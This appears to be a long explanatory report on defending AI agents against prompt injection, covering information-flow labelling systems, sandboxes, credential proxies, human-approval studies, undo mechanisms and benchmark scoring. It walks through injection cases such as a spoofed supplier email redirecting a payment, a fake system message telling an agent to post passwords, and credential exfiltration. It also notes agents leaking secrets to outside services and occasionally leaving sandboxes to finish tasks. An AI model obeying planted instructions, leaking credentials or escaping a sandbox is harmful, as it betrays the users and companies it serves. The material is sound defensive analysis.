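In ordinary software, engineers can trace which inputs affected which output, but nobody can do this precisely for a language model. It is safest to assume that everything in the context influenced everything the model wrote. Once the invoice assistant has read an outsider's email, every call it proposes is therefore treated as untrusted, even one that would make the correct payment.

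The usual workaround is to keep untrusted text out of the main model's context. The software stores the email in a variable, such as `email_1`, and shows the main model only the variable's name. If the task requires reading the email, a second model with no tools reads it, and the software stores its answer in another variable. Costa and colleagues credit this idea, the Dual LLM pattern, to Simon Willison.

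### Refusing a payment to a new account

Suppose the company allows payments of up to 10,000 euros and keeps no list of payees. An attacker posing as the paper supplier emails the company to say that the supplier has changed banks. An employee then asks the assistant to pay invoice 4471 using the bank details in the supplier's latest email.

1. The request enters the main model's context with the label T.
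2. The main model calls `find_invoice` for number 4471. The number came from the employee and the company trusts its own records, so the amount of 8,200 euros is T.
3. The main model calls `read_email`. The software labels the email U, stores it as `email_1` and shows the main model only that name.
4. The main model asks the second model for the account number in `email_1`. The software stores the answer as `account_1`, also U.
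5. The main model proposes a payment of 8,200 euros to `account_1`.

| Part of the call | Where it came from | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to pay | The employee's request | T |
| 8,200 euros | The company's invoice record | T |
| The account number | The attacker's email | U |

The combined label is T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U, so the enforcement point refuses the payment, even though the policy permits both the tool and the amount. It would also refuse if the supplier really had changed banks. An employee would then have to phone the supplier and enter the new account in the company's records, which a careful accounts department would do anyway.

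The same rule catches the inflated invoice that passed the policy for individual calls. If the assistant takes the 9,800 euro amount from the email, that amount is untrusted and the payment fails.

But the rule can also block the correct payment. In the original version of the task, the employee asked for "the invoice that the paper supplier sent this morning", so the invoice number has to come from the email. The number is then untrusted, and the record that `find_invoice` returns is also untrusted under the rule for tool results. The company can't pay anything unless it makes an exception for this tool, on the grounds that an email can influence which record the tool looks up but not what the record contains. With that exception, a hostile email could still cause the company to pay a genuine invoice other than the intended one, perhaps one it is disputing.

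### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes the separation further. One model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. For the employee's original request, the program might look like this:

```
email   = read_email(sender="paper supplier", date="today")
number  = ask_reader("Which invoice number is in this email?", email)
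invoice = find_invoice(number)
make_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line, a model without tools reads the email and returns the number. The interpreter records that `number` came from the email and that `invoice` depends on `number`. Before each tool call, it checks those origins against the company's policy for the tool. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), this allows finer distinctions than a sandbox, which might permit all outgoing email and so let an injected instruction send secrets in a plausible message.

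Because the program exists before any model reads the email, nothing in the email can add a tool call. The email can still change the values that the program handles. If the program includes a condition, such as paying only when the email mentions a discount, the email can also determine which branch runs. Each tool's policy determines whether a bad value reaches that tool.

This guarantee holds only if

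- the user's request is genuine and contains no hostile text that the user pasted in
- the model that writes the program understands the request, and no tool description misleads it
- the labels on incoming data are correct
- every tool call goes through the interpreter, and the interpreter has no flaw that an attacker can exploit.

A poisoned tool description of the kind MCPTox tested would break the second condition, so the company still has to review its tool servers.

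The interpreter is also hard to get right. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features such as exceptions make these programs difficult to analyze in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. For example, an email that causes an error on one line can determine whether the next line runs. The paper recommends replacing Python with a small language designed for security.

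### FIDES: deciding one step at a time

In FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the main model proposes one call at a time, so it doesn't need a complete program at the start. Trusted results go directly into the model's context. The software hides a result in a variable only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. The model can also inspect a hidden value, but the context then takes on that value's label.

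FIDES can also limit the form of the second model's answers. Suppose a user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of the last three emails requests a meeting. The main model needs to know only whether there is a request, so FIDES forces the second model to answer true or false. A policy can permit the main model to act on that answer, because an attacker who controls the emails controls only one bit of what the main model sees. The second model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

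Costa and colleagues prove that their label checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take the sequence of tool calls that the agent actually made, and let g be the combined effect of those calls on stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ have the same public part, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public part

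No secret therefore gets copied into public data, directly or through a calculation. But an observer can still learn from which calls the agent makes. If the agent posts "payment approved" only when the bank balance exceeds 10,000 euros, the message contains no secret, yet anyone who sees it learns something about the balance. Preventing this would essentially mean forbidding any public action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The proof also treats the model as deterministic, and the system, like CaMeL, assumes that user messages and tool descriptions can be trusted.

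### How many tasks FIDES completes

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks in four simulated workplaces. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs. The bottom row is the unweighted average of the four workplaces.

| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no checks (GPT-4o) | Ordinary agent with label checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES with label checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES with label checks (o1) |
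|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 60.8% |

In the paper's headline comparison, FIDES had a higher task completion rate than an ordinary agent under the same checks, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. A company that currently has no checks would see fewer tasks completed, because FIDES's completion rate was lower than an unprotected agent's by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1.

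Both models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables. But the rules also cause some of the loss. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the agent has to look at data before it can decide what to do, for example by reading a file and following the instructions in it. Most of these tasks fail because the data is untrusted. o1 already completed 56.2% of the banking tasks, which equals the share that don't require this, so a better model would have little room to improve under the same rules. The tested version left out the restricted true-or-false answers, which might have let the agent complete some of the failed tasks.

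Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary GPT-4o agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. When FIDES ran with its label checks off, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the main model from revealing a hidden value and acting on it.

Two choices in the test make the zero weaker evidence for the invoice company. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The payment rule also checked only the decision to pay and ignored the labels of the arguments. That was enough against an attack that instructs the agent to make particular calls, but it would have allowed the payment to `account_1`, where only the account number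 was untrusted. The company would need the stricter rule, which could prevent the agent from completing more tasks.

### The 2026 release in Agent Framework

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced that it had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the feature as experimental and demonstrates it on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. In the demonstration, an attacker files a normal-looking report that ends with a fake system message telling the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment.

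The developer has labeled bug reports untrusted and file contents private. In the demonstration, the main model reads the report directly and may fall for the fake message. It can open the password file, but doing so makes its context private, and the framework then blocks the comment because the comment tool accepts only public content. If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file instead, the framework would have blocked that too, because the developer set the file-writing tool to refuse untrusted input. A setting can turn each of these blocks into a request for human approval. By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a second model without tools.

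One important limitation Microsoft lists is that the software treats a tool's output as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label it. At the invoice company, a missing label on `read_email` would make the software trust the attacker's account number, and the payment would go through without warning. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more calls, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept that.

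Labels also have to stay attached to data as it moves between programs. Microsoft has developed a way to attach them to MCP messages and worked with GitHub to add them to GitHub's MCP server. That server labels content from public repositories untrusted and content from private ones trusted. This is a reasonable starting point, though a private repository can contain text copied from outside. Support in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental and doesn't yet cover all tools or other companies' servers. For those, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds labels, but someone has to write a labeling function and choose or write a policy for each tool. Letting an unknown server label its own results is risky because a malicious one could label everything trusted.

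### FORGE's comparison of two policies

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different rule could save some of the lost tasks. Its system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links each event to those that may have influenced it. Before a tool call runs, FORGE checks the graph against written rules.

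They compared two sets of rules. One follows FIDES and refuses any consequential call if untrusted content is in the context. The other, which they call the provenance policy, checks the values in the call. Even after the agent has read untrusted text, this policy allows an action if the user asked for that kind of action and the destination appears in the user's request or in trusted records. The invoice assistant could therefore read the attacker's email and still pay the account on file, but not the new account.

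The tests used AgentDojo 1.2.2 with its built-in agent and gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Each configuration ran five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In the runs shown here, the agent also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, a simple defense included in the benchmark.

| Added defense | Benign task success | Task success under attack | Attack success rate, benchmark's score | Attack success rate, blocked calls excluded |
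|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools from the request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The last two columns differ because of one Slack attack, which tries to make the agent invite a stranger, add him to a channel and remove him from the workspace. AgentDojo scores this attack from the calls the agent attempted, so it can report a success even when the enforcement point blocked them all. In the runs with the provenance policy, AgentDojo counted 33 such successes, although FORGE had refused all 110 of the attacker's calls. AgentDojo's own score (the native score) therefore partly measures how often the model attempts the attacker's calls, while the corrected score is closer to the harm done. A comparison of two defenses has to use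 the same score for both.

After this correction, 12 of 4,745 attacks succeeded under the FIDES policy and 10 under the provenance policy. In all of them, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. FORGE could not block these attacks because it checks tool calls, not final answers.

The two policies were therefore about equally secure here, but agents completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the provenance policy. The FIDES policy refused at least one call in 287 of the 485 runs without an attack, and the agent recovered and finished the task in only 10 of those. The provenance policy refused at least one call in 151 runs, and the agent finished the task in 36. Attempts to recover from refused calls also make runs longer. The average run lasted 5.9 seconds without an added defense, 7.7 with the provenance policy and 10.2 with the FIDES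 policy.

Palumbo and colleagues applied FIDES's policy to an agent that couldn't hide untrusted text in variables, so this is not a fair test of FIDES as a whole. The 33.2% is best compared with the 41.9% average for the ordinary agent under label checks in Costa and colleagues' study. FIDES itself did better than that agent. The provenance policy's 62.5% may also depend on how well its rules suit AgentDojo's tools. Those rules might work poorly on other tasks, as ActGov's policies did on tasks they weren't written for.

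The provenance policy has a weakness that strict labels avoid. It checks whether a value appears in a trusted source, but not always why the agent chose it. In a few runs without the repeated request, a user asked for a hotel in Paris under a certain price, and the attacker got the agent to book the most expensive one. The policy allowed the booking because the hotel was in the trusted catalog and the dates matched the user's. Similarly, an attacker might get the invoice assistant to pay a different supplier whose account is also on file, unless another rule ties the payment to the right invoice.

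### When labels spread until little is allowed

One objection to information-flow control is that it can make agents fail more tasks. In Costa and colleagues' test, turning on label checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack. In Agent Framework, too, a single untrusted item in the context makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that item.

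Finer labels help, such as labeling the parts of an email separately. A mail server can often verify the sender's address, so the address could be trusted even when the body isn't. Costa and colleagues also cite work that tries to identify which messages influenced a model's answer, so that only those need to affect its label. But if that method misses a message that mattered, the answer gets a label that is too permissive.

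Another option is to block only dangerous combinations. Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule that blocks an email to an outsider only if both untrusted text and sensitive data influenced it. With GPT-4.1-mini, an agent given only a written warning sent a top-secret file to the attacker in all five trials. Under the rule, the agent never sent the file and still completed the ordinary task in all five. Five trials of one attack are a small test, and the rule wouldn't protect the invoice company's money, since an attacker can redirect a payment without stealing any sensitive data.

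These replies reduce the loss but don't remove it. In the FORGE figures, letting a model choose the permitted tools lowers benign task success by about 10 percentage points, and the provenance policy lowers it by about 21. The first defense may well be enough for an agent that books meeting rooms. An agent that can move money has more reason to accept the larger loss for a rule that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, particularly if its tasks are as repetitive as the invoice assistant's.

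### When the plan depends on untrusted text

CaMeL works well when the user's request determines the steps, but many useful requests don't. For example, a user who asks an agent to fix a reported bug wants it to read the report and work out what to do, and the next step may depend on a page the report links to.

Restricted answers are the best reply so far. If the company has 32 open invoices and the second model must pick one of them, the email controls at most 5 bits of the main model's decision, since 2⁵ = 32. That is too little to carry a new instruction, but the email can still cause a wrong choice, and a single bit is enough to cause harm if the question is whether to pay. The company should therefore let an email answer only questions where any of the possible answers would be acceptable.

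Hiding text can also lead an agent to guess. In one banking task, a user wanted the agent to change a password if it noticed a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was hidden, so the model relied on the amount alone and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, but the same guess could be wrong if the customer had just made a large purchase.

A user who tells an agent to do whatever a document says gives authority to whoever wrote it. If that could be anyone, no labeling scheme can separate the user's wishes from the writer's. Refusing or asking the user is then correct, even though it counts as a failed task on a benchmark.

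### When false content misleads without changing the plan

An attacker can sometimes do harm without adding a tool call. Costa et al. describe an assistant that summarizes three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One of the emails contains an instruction for the second model to write an empty summary. The plan doesn't change and the assistant makes only the calls the user wanted, but the colleague receives nothing useful. The hotel recommendations in the FORGE tests worked in much the same way.

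For actions such as payments, the company can require that both the decision to call the tool and the arguments passed to it be based on trusted data. This rule doesn't work for a summary of outside emails, which has to contain untrusted text. The software can at least show the user which parts of an answer came from untrusted sources, as Costa and colleagues suggest.

Whether that helps depends on what the reader does next. Suppose the assistant correctly reports that, according to an email, the supplier has changed banks, and marks the new account number as untrusted. If the employee copies the number into a new request, it is labeled T because it arrives as the user's own words, and the payment goes through.

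## Sandboxes, credentials, human approval and undo

An enforcement point allows or blocks a tool call based on information available before the call runs, so a permitted call can still do something nobody expected. Suppose a developer at the invoice company uses a coding agent to maintain the payment server, and the agent runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command that compiles a program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this command as an example. If one of the program's dependencies is malicious, its build script can read the developer's SSH key and change the command-line settings, and neither action is visible in the text of the command.

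### What a filter on the command's text misses

Many coding agents have a filter that compares each command with a list of patterns before running it. Three of the six agents that Zhong and colleagues compared came with more than 100 such rules. To prevent file deletion, a filter has to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, a line of Python that does the same thing, and many other alternatives. One command can also have many different effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

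Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 of them, a filter failed because it checked the command rather than its effect. In 77, the agent used a shell command to get around a rule that applied only to its built-in file tools. The reports show how these controls fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage, because people post about failures much more often than about uneventful sessions, and 83 of the reports describe a weakness without demonstrated harm.

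### What the operating system can restrict

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, whatever its text looks like.

| What the sandbox limits | Effect on the malicious build script |
|---|---|
| Files | It can't change the command-line settings, or read the SSH key if the sandbox also limits reading |
| Processes | Any program it starts has the same limits |
| Network destinations | It can't send the key to a site that isn't on the approved list |

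*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains how the coding tool Cursor sandboxes its agents. On a Mac, Cursor uses Seatbelt, an Apple mechanism that applies one set of limits to a command and everything the command starts. On Linux, it uses Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block unsafe requests to the operating system. Claude Code limits network access by sending all traffic through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks the destination.

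Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read, and without file limits, it could get around the network limits. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files outside the project folder but not write to them, so the network limits are the main protection for a user's SSH keys.

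The invoice company could also put its payment server in a sandbox that allows connections only to the bank. A malicious package on the server could then not send stolen data to an attacker's site. But a malicious payment server could still order a payment to the wrong account, because the sandbox allows it to send orders to the bank.

### Where sandboxes leave gaps

A sandbox doesn't protect what the agent needs for its work, so the agent can still delete the project's own files. Legitimate commands often need something outside the sandbox, and many agents then ask the user to rerun the command without the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes take a lot of upkeep because somebody has to configure each new capability. That may help explain why only two of the six agents in Zhong and colleagues' comparison had their sandbox on by default. Haugland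 says a third of requests on Cursor's supported platforms run in a sandbox.

A sandbox may also cover less than users assume. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Anthropic warns that file tools and MCP servers still run outside it unless the user puts the whole program in a container or virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* adds that some agents' sandboxes fail inside containers without warning, and commands then run unrestricted. Models have also occasionally left a sandbox on their own in order to finish a task.

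Even a correctly working network limit can let data out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make the agent use that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers, so they were on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. Approving a destination permits everything a program can do there, which the invoice company should consider before approving a file-sharing site.

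### Keeping secrets away from the agent

An agent can't leak credentials it can't access. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defenses by persuading an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Label checks like those in FIDES might not have helped, because the instructions came from the user and would count as trusted. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network destinations reliably stop this kind of attack.

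Some tasks do require a credential, though. Claude Code's web version handles code uploads to GitHub like this:

1. The agent's sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy.
2. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the upload goes to the permitted branch (a separate line of changes in the project).
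3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and sends it on.

The real token never enters the sandbox or the model's context. Claude Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine and gives the agent a token with reduced permissions for each session, which the user can cancel separately. A short lifetime and a narrow scope limit how long a thief can use a stolen token and what they can do with it. The ideal credential for the invoice assistant would permit one payment of 8,200 euros to the account on file and expire within minutes, though the bank may not offer one.

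TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case where nobody had limited the credentials. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose AI Scout product observed the sessions. An engineer had asked a coding assistant to review software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a file containing a GitLab access token. The file also held production passwords and credentials for the personnel and business intelligence systems. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. Later, in a copy of the project without the file, it listed all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share), which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

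This is one vendor's account of an unnamed customer, and it mentions no misuse of the passwords. But the sequence is plausible and didn't require an attacker. A sandbox probably wouldn't have prevented it, because the file was part of the project, the sandbox would have had to allow connections to the AI service, and NVIDIA warns that process sandboxes in containers don't hide environment variables. A proxy holding only the GitLab token would have let the assistant do its job without seeing any passwords.

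### How often people are asked, and how often they accept

How well human approval protects against the remaining risks depends on how often the agent asks for it and whether people notice a harmful request among the harmless ones.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined approval in 15 agent systems and found that most ask users to approve individual commands or calls, which can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day for a software developer. Sandboxes reduce this number because agents can run commands inside them without asking. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts in its internal use of Claude Code, and Haugland reports that Cursor's agents stop 40% less often in a sandbox. The companies counted different things, so these percentages don't show which sandbox is better.

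People approve nearly all the requests they get. Anthropic at first reported an approval rate of about 93% for Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do seem to read some requests carefully.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. Researchers have to plant harmful requests to measure whether reviewers notice them.

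### Whether people notice a harmful request

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

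Auto mode, which uses a model to review each call instead of asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they might have been more careful on their own machines. Auto mode's score also depends on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed considerably more than the 17% Anthropic had reported at the time, partly because it didn't check file edits.

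The contents of the approval prompt matter too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice company's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note get the agent to copy the full invoice rows into the auditor's file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

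They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this, with 20 people using each of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
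| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People given more information made fewer unsafe approvals but took about twice as long to decide. The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two rows was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase).

Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. In Anthropic's study, where the dangerous prompt appeared once among many routine ones, people approved it 86.4% of the time. Differences in tasks and participants may partly explain the gap, but harmful requests are also rare in practice, so 86.4% is probably closer to what a company should expect from developers who approve prompts routinely.

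People without a software background did somewhat better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), though the requests were easier to understand. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. That figure partly reflects what people wanted, since 88% of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few travelers would mind.

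Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided each time. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the actions outside the task that they were asked about.

### Asking less often

These results favor reserving human approval for a few important actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's position that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. It also mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire out reviewers. An attacker could get an agent to make many harmless requests before the harmful one. If detection really falls from 17% to 5% over a long session, this tactic would make reviewers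 less likely to catch the harmful request.

The invoice assistant could require approval only for payments to an account that isn't on file, and the prompt could show the new account number beside the old one. This would also help with the employee who copies an account number from a suspicious email into a new request, because the number would still differ from the one on file.

### Staging changes before committing them

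If people miss harmful requests, software can make some mistakes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files, which works like this:

1. The agent's commands run normally, but YoloFS stores every change separately and leaves the original files alone.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed.
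3. If the changes look wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit anything itself.

In one test, Claude Code ran with YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. It noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script's deletion of the source folder, but the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the combination succeeded about as often as Claude Code alone (99% against 98%) and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

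The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. No people took part in the final review, and a user who approves 97% of prompts may also approve a long list of file changes without reading it.

### Comparing the result with what was approved

For some tasks, software can do the final comparison. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, which checks the changes a call makes before they become permanent. Suppose the company approves marking an invoice as paid, but the database has a trigger (a rule that runs automatically after a change) that also sends the supplier a notification. The command works as written, but nobody approved the notification.

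EffectMatch runs the command in a transaction, which lets a database hold changes temporarily. Let A be the list of approved changes and E the list of changes that occurred. EffectMatch commits the transaction only if

E is complete and E = A

It cancels the transaction if any change is extra, missing or altered. It also does not commit if it can't establish that E includes every change.

In one test, hidden triggers changed the results of three database tasks while the commands stayed the same. A rule that checked only the commands let through all 27 faulty runs. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and committed all nine correct runs. But somebody has to write A in advance, and it must not come from the agent. For these tasks, A was derived from the request, the starting data and business rules. The invoice company could do the same, since its records determine which invoice to mark as paid. Nobody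 could list the exact changes in advance for an agent fixing an unfamiliar bug.

### What cannot be undone

Among the file misuse reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. Some actions cannot be reversed even with good backups, so the company has to prevent them.

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a file | Stage the change | Restore a snapshot or backup, if one exists |
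| Updating a database | Hold the transaction open | Enter a correction, though others may have used the wrong data |
| Reading a secret | Block the read | Replace the secret; nobody can make the reader forget it |
| Sending an email | Keep it as a draft | Send a correction |
| Making a payment | Hold the order | Ask the bank or the recipient to return the money |

Some outside services don't let a company stage an action or fully check what happened. Zhang and colleagues state that EffectMatch can't roll back actions on these services. For example, if a bank's reply to a payment order gets lost, EffectMatch records the result as unknown and stops any work that depends on it. Sending the order again is safe only if both orders carry the same identifier and the bank recognizes the repeat.

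The company can give itself more time by holding payments in its own system before sending them. The assistant would add each payment to a draft batch during the day, and ordinary software would compare every account and amount with the invoice records. An employee would look at the mismatches and then release the batch. Until then, the company could cancel a wrong payment by deleting it from the batch.

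## Testing the controls: benchmarks, adaptive attackers and error rates

Progent, FIDES, FORGE and ActGov all have scores on the AgentDojo benchmark. How much weight those scores deserve depends on AgentDojo's tasks and attacks.

### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulate four workplaces: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools that read and change its data. One test goes like this:

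1. The agent receives a user task, such as paying a bill.
2. The benchmark puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and where the agent will look during the task.
3. The agent calls tools until it gives a final answer.
4. One piece of ordinary code checks whether the agent did the user's task. Another checks whether it did what the attacker wanted, for example by looking for a payment to the attacker's account.

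A language model could grade a wider range of tasks, but an attack that fools the agent might fool the grader too.

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and pairs each one with every attacker goal in the same simulated environment. The first release had 629 pairs, and a later version has 949. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reports that 560 of the 949 are in the office environment, so an average over all pairs mostly reflects office tasks.

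There are three scores:

- Benign task success is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Task success under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker reaches the goal.

The scores have to be read together, because an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of 0% and is useless. An attack can also fail because the agent can't carry it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request.

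### Flawed scoring and easy tasks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that some AgentDojo tasks are impossible under attack because the attacker's text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill. Some of the benchmark's success checks are also too strict. In one Slack task, an agent that sends the right message fails if it also sends another one. After the researchers fixed these problems, an undefended GPT-4o agent's task success under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

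Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a bigger problem in ASB, the other benchmark in Progent's evaluation. ASB adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate against undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Progent reduced the attack success rate on ASB from 70.3% to 3.9%, but the starting figure is probably inflated in the same way, which makes the reduction less impressive.

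AgentDojo's tasks are also unusually predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can plan all but six of the 97 tasks before it reads anything. A defense can therefore do well by holding the agent to its first plan. It can also do well by ignoring every instruction in outside content, because AgentDojo rarely includes a helpful one, such as a website's request to log in first.

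Their benchmark, AgentDyn, removes both shortcuts.

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Tasks that require replanning along the way | 6 | 60 |
| Helpful instructions in outside content | Rare | In every task |
| Average steps per task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Average tools available | 20 | 33 |

Defenses that looked nearly perfect on AgentDojo did badly here. Filters that remove suspicious text also removed helpful instructions, and task success fell almost to zero. CaMeL and other defenses that depend on an initial plan also failed many tasks.

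Writing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work. *MetaPI* (2026) instead constructs injection tests from an existing agent benchmark.

### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

AgentDyn's harder tasks still use AgentDojo's standard attack by default. The attack is a fixed message that tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's, so a developer can read it before building a defense. Debenedetti and colleagues, who created AgentDojo, warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops one specific attack, and they intended other researchers to add attacks that adapt to defenses.

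Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a defense that uses a language model to rewrite each tool result without suspicious instructions. No standard attack on AgentDojo succeeded against it with GPT-4o. But 30% of cases succeeded when the researchers tried three kinds of attack in turn on the Slack tasks: a standard attack, texts that look like harmless background information, and attacks that a language model revised up to 10 times with knowledge of the defense. PromptArmor, a similar defense with a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, let through 75.5%.

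*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defenses in this way. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, according to the summary in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

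That attacker had full knowledge of each defense and often had human help, which makes the test hard to repeat. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automate a cheaper version. Their attacker doesn't know which defense is in place and sees only how often an attack works:

1. AutoDojo starts with attack texts from earlier research and counts how many user tasks each one disrupts.
2. A language model reads the results and suggests why some texts failed.
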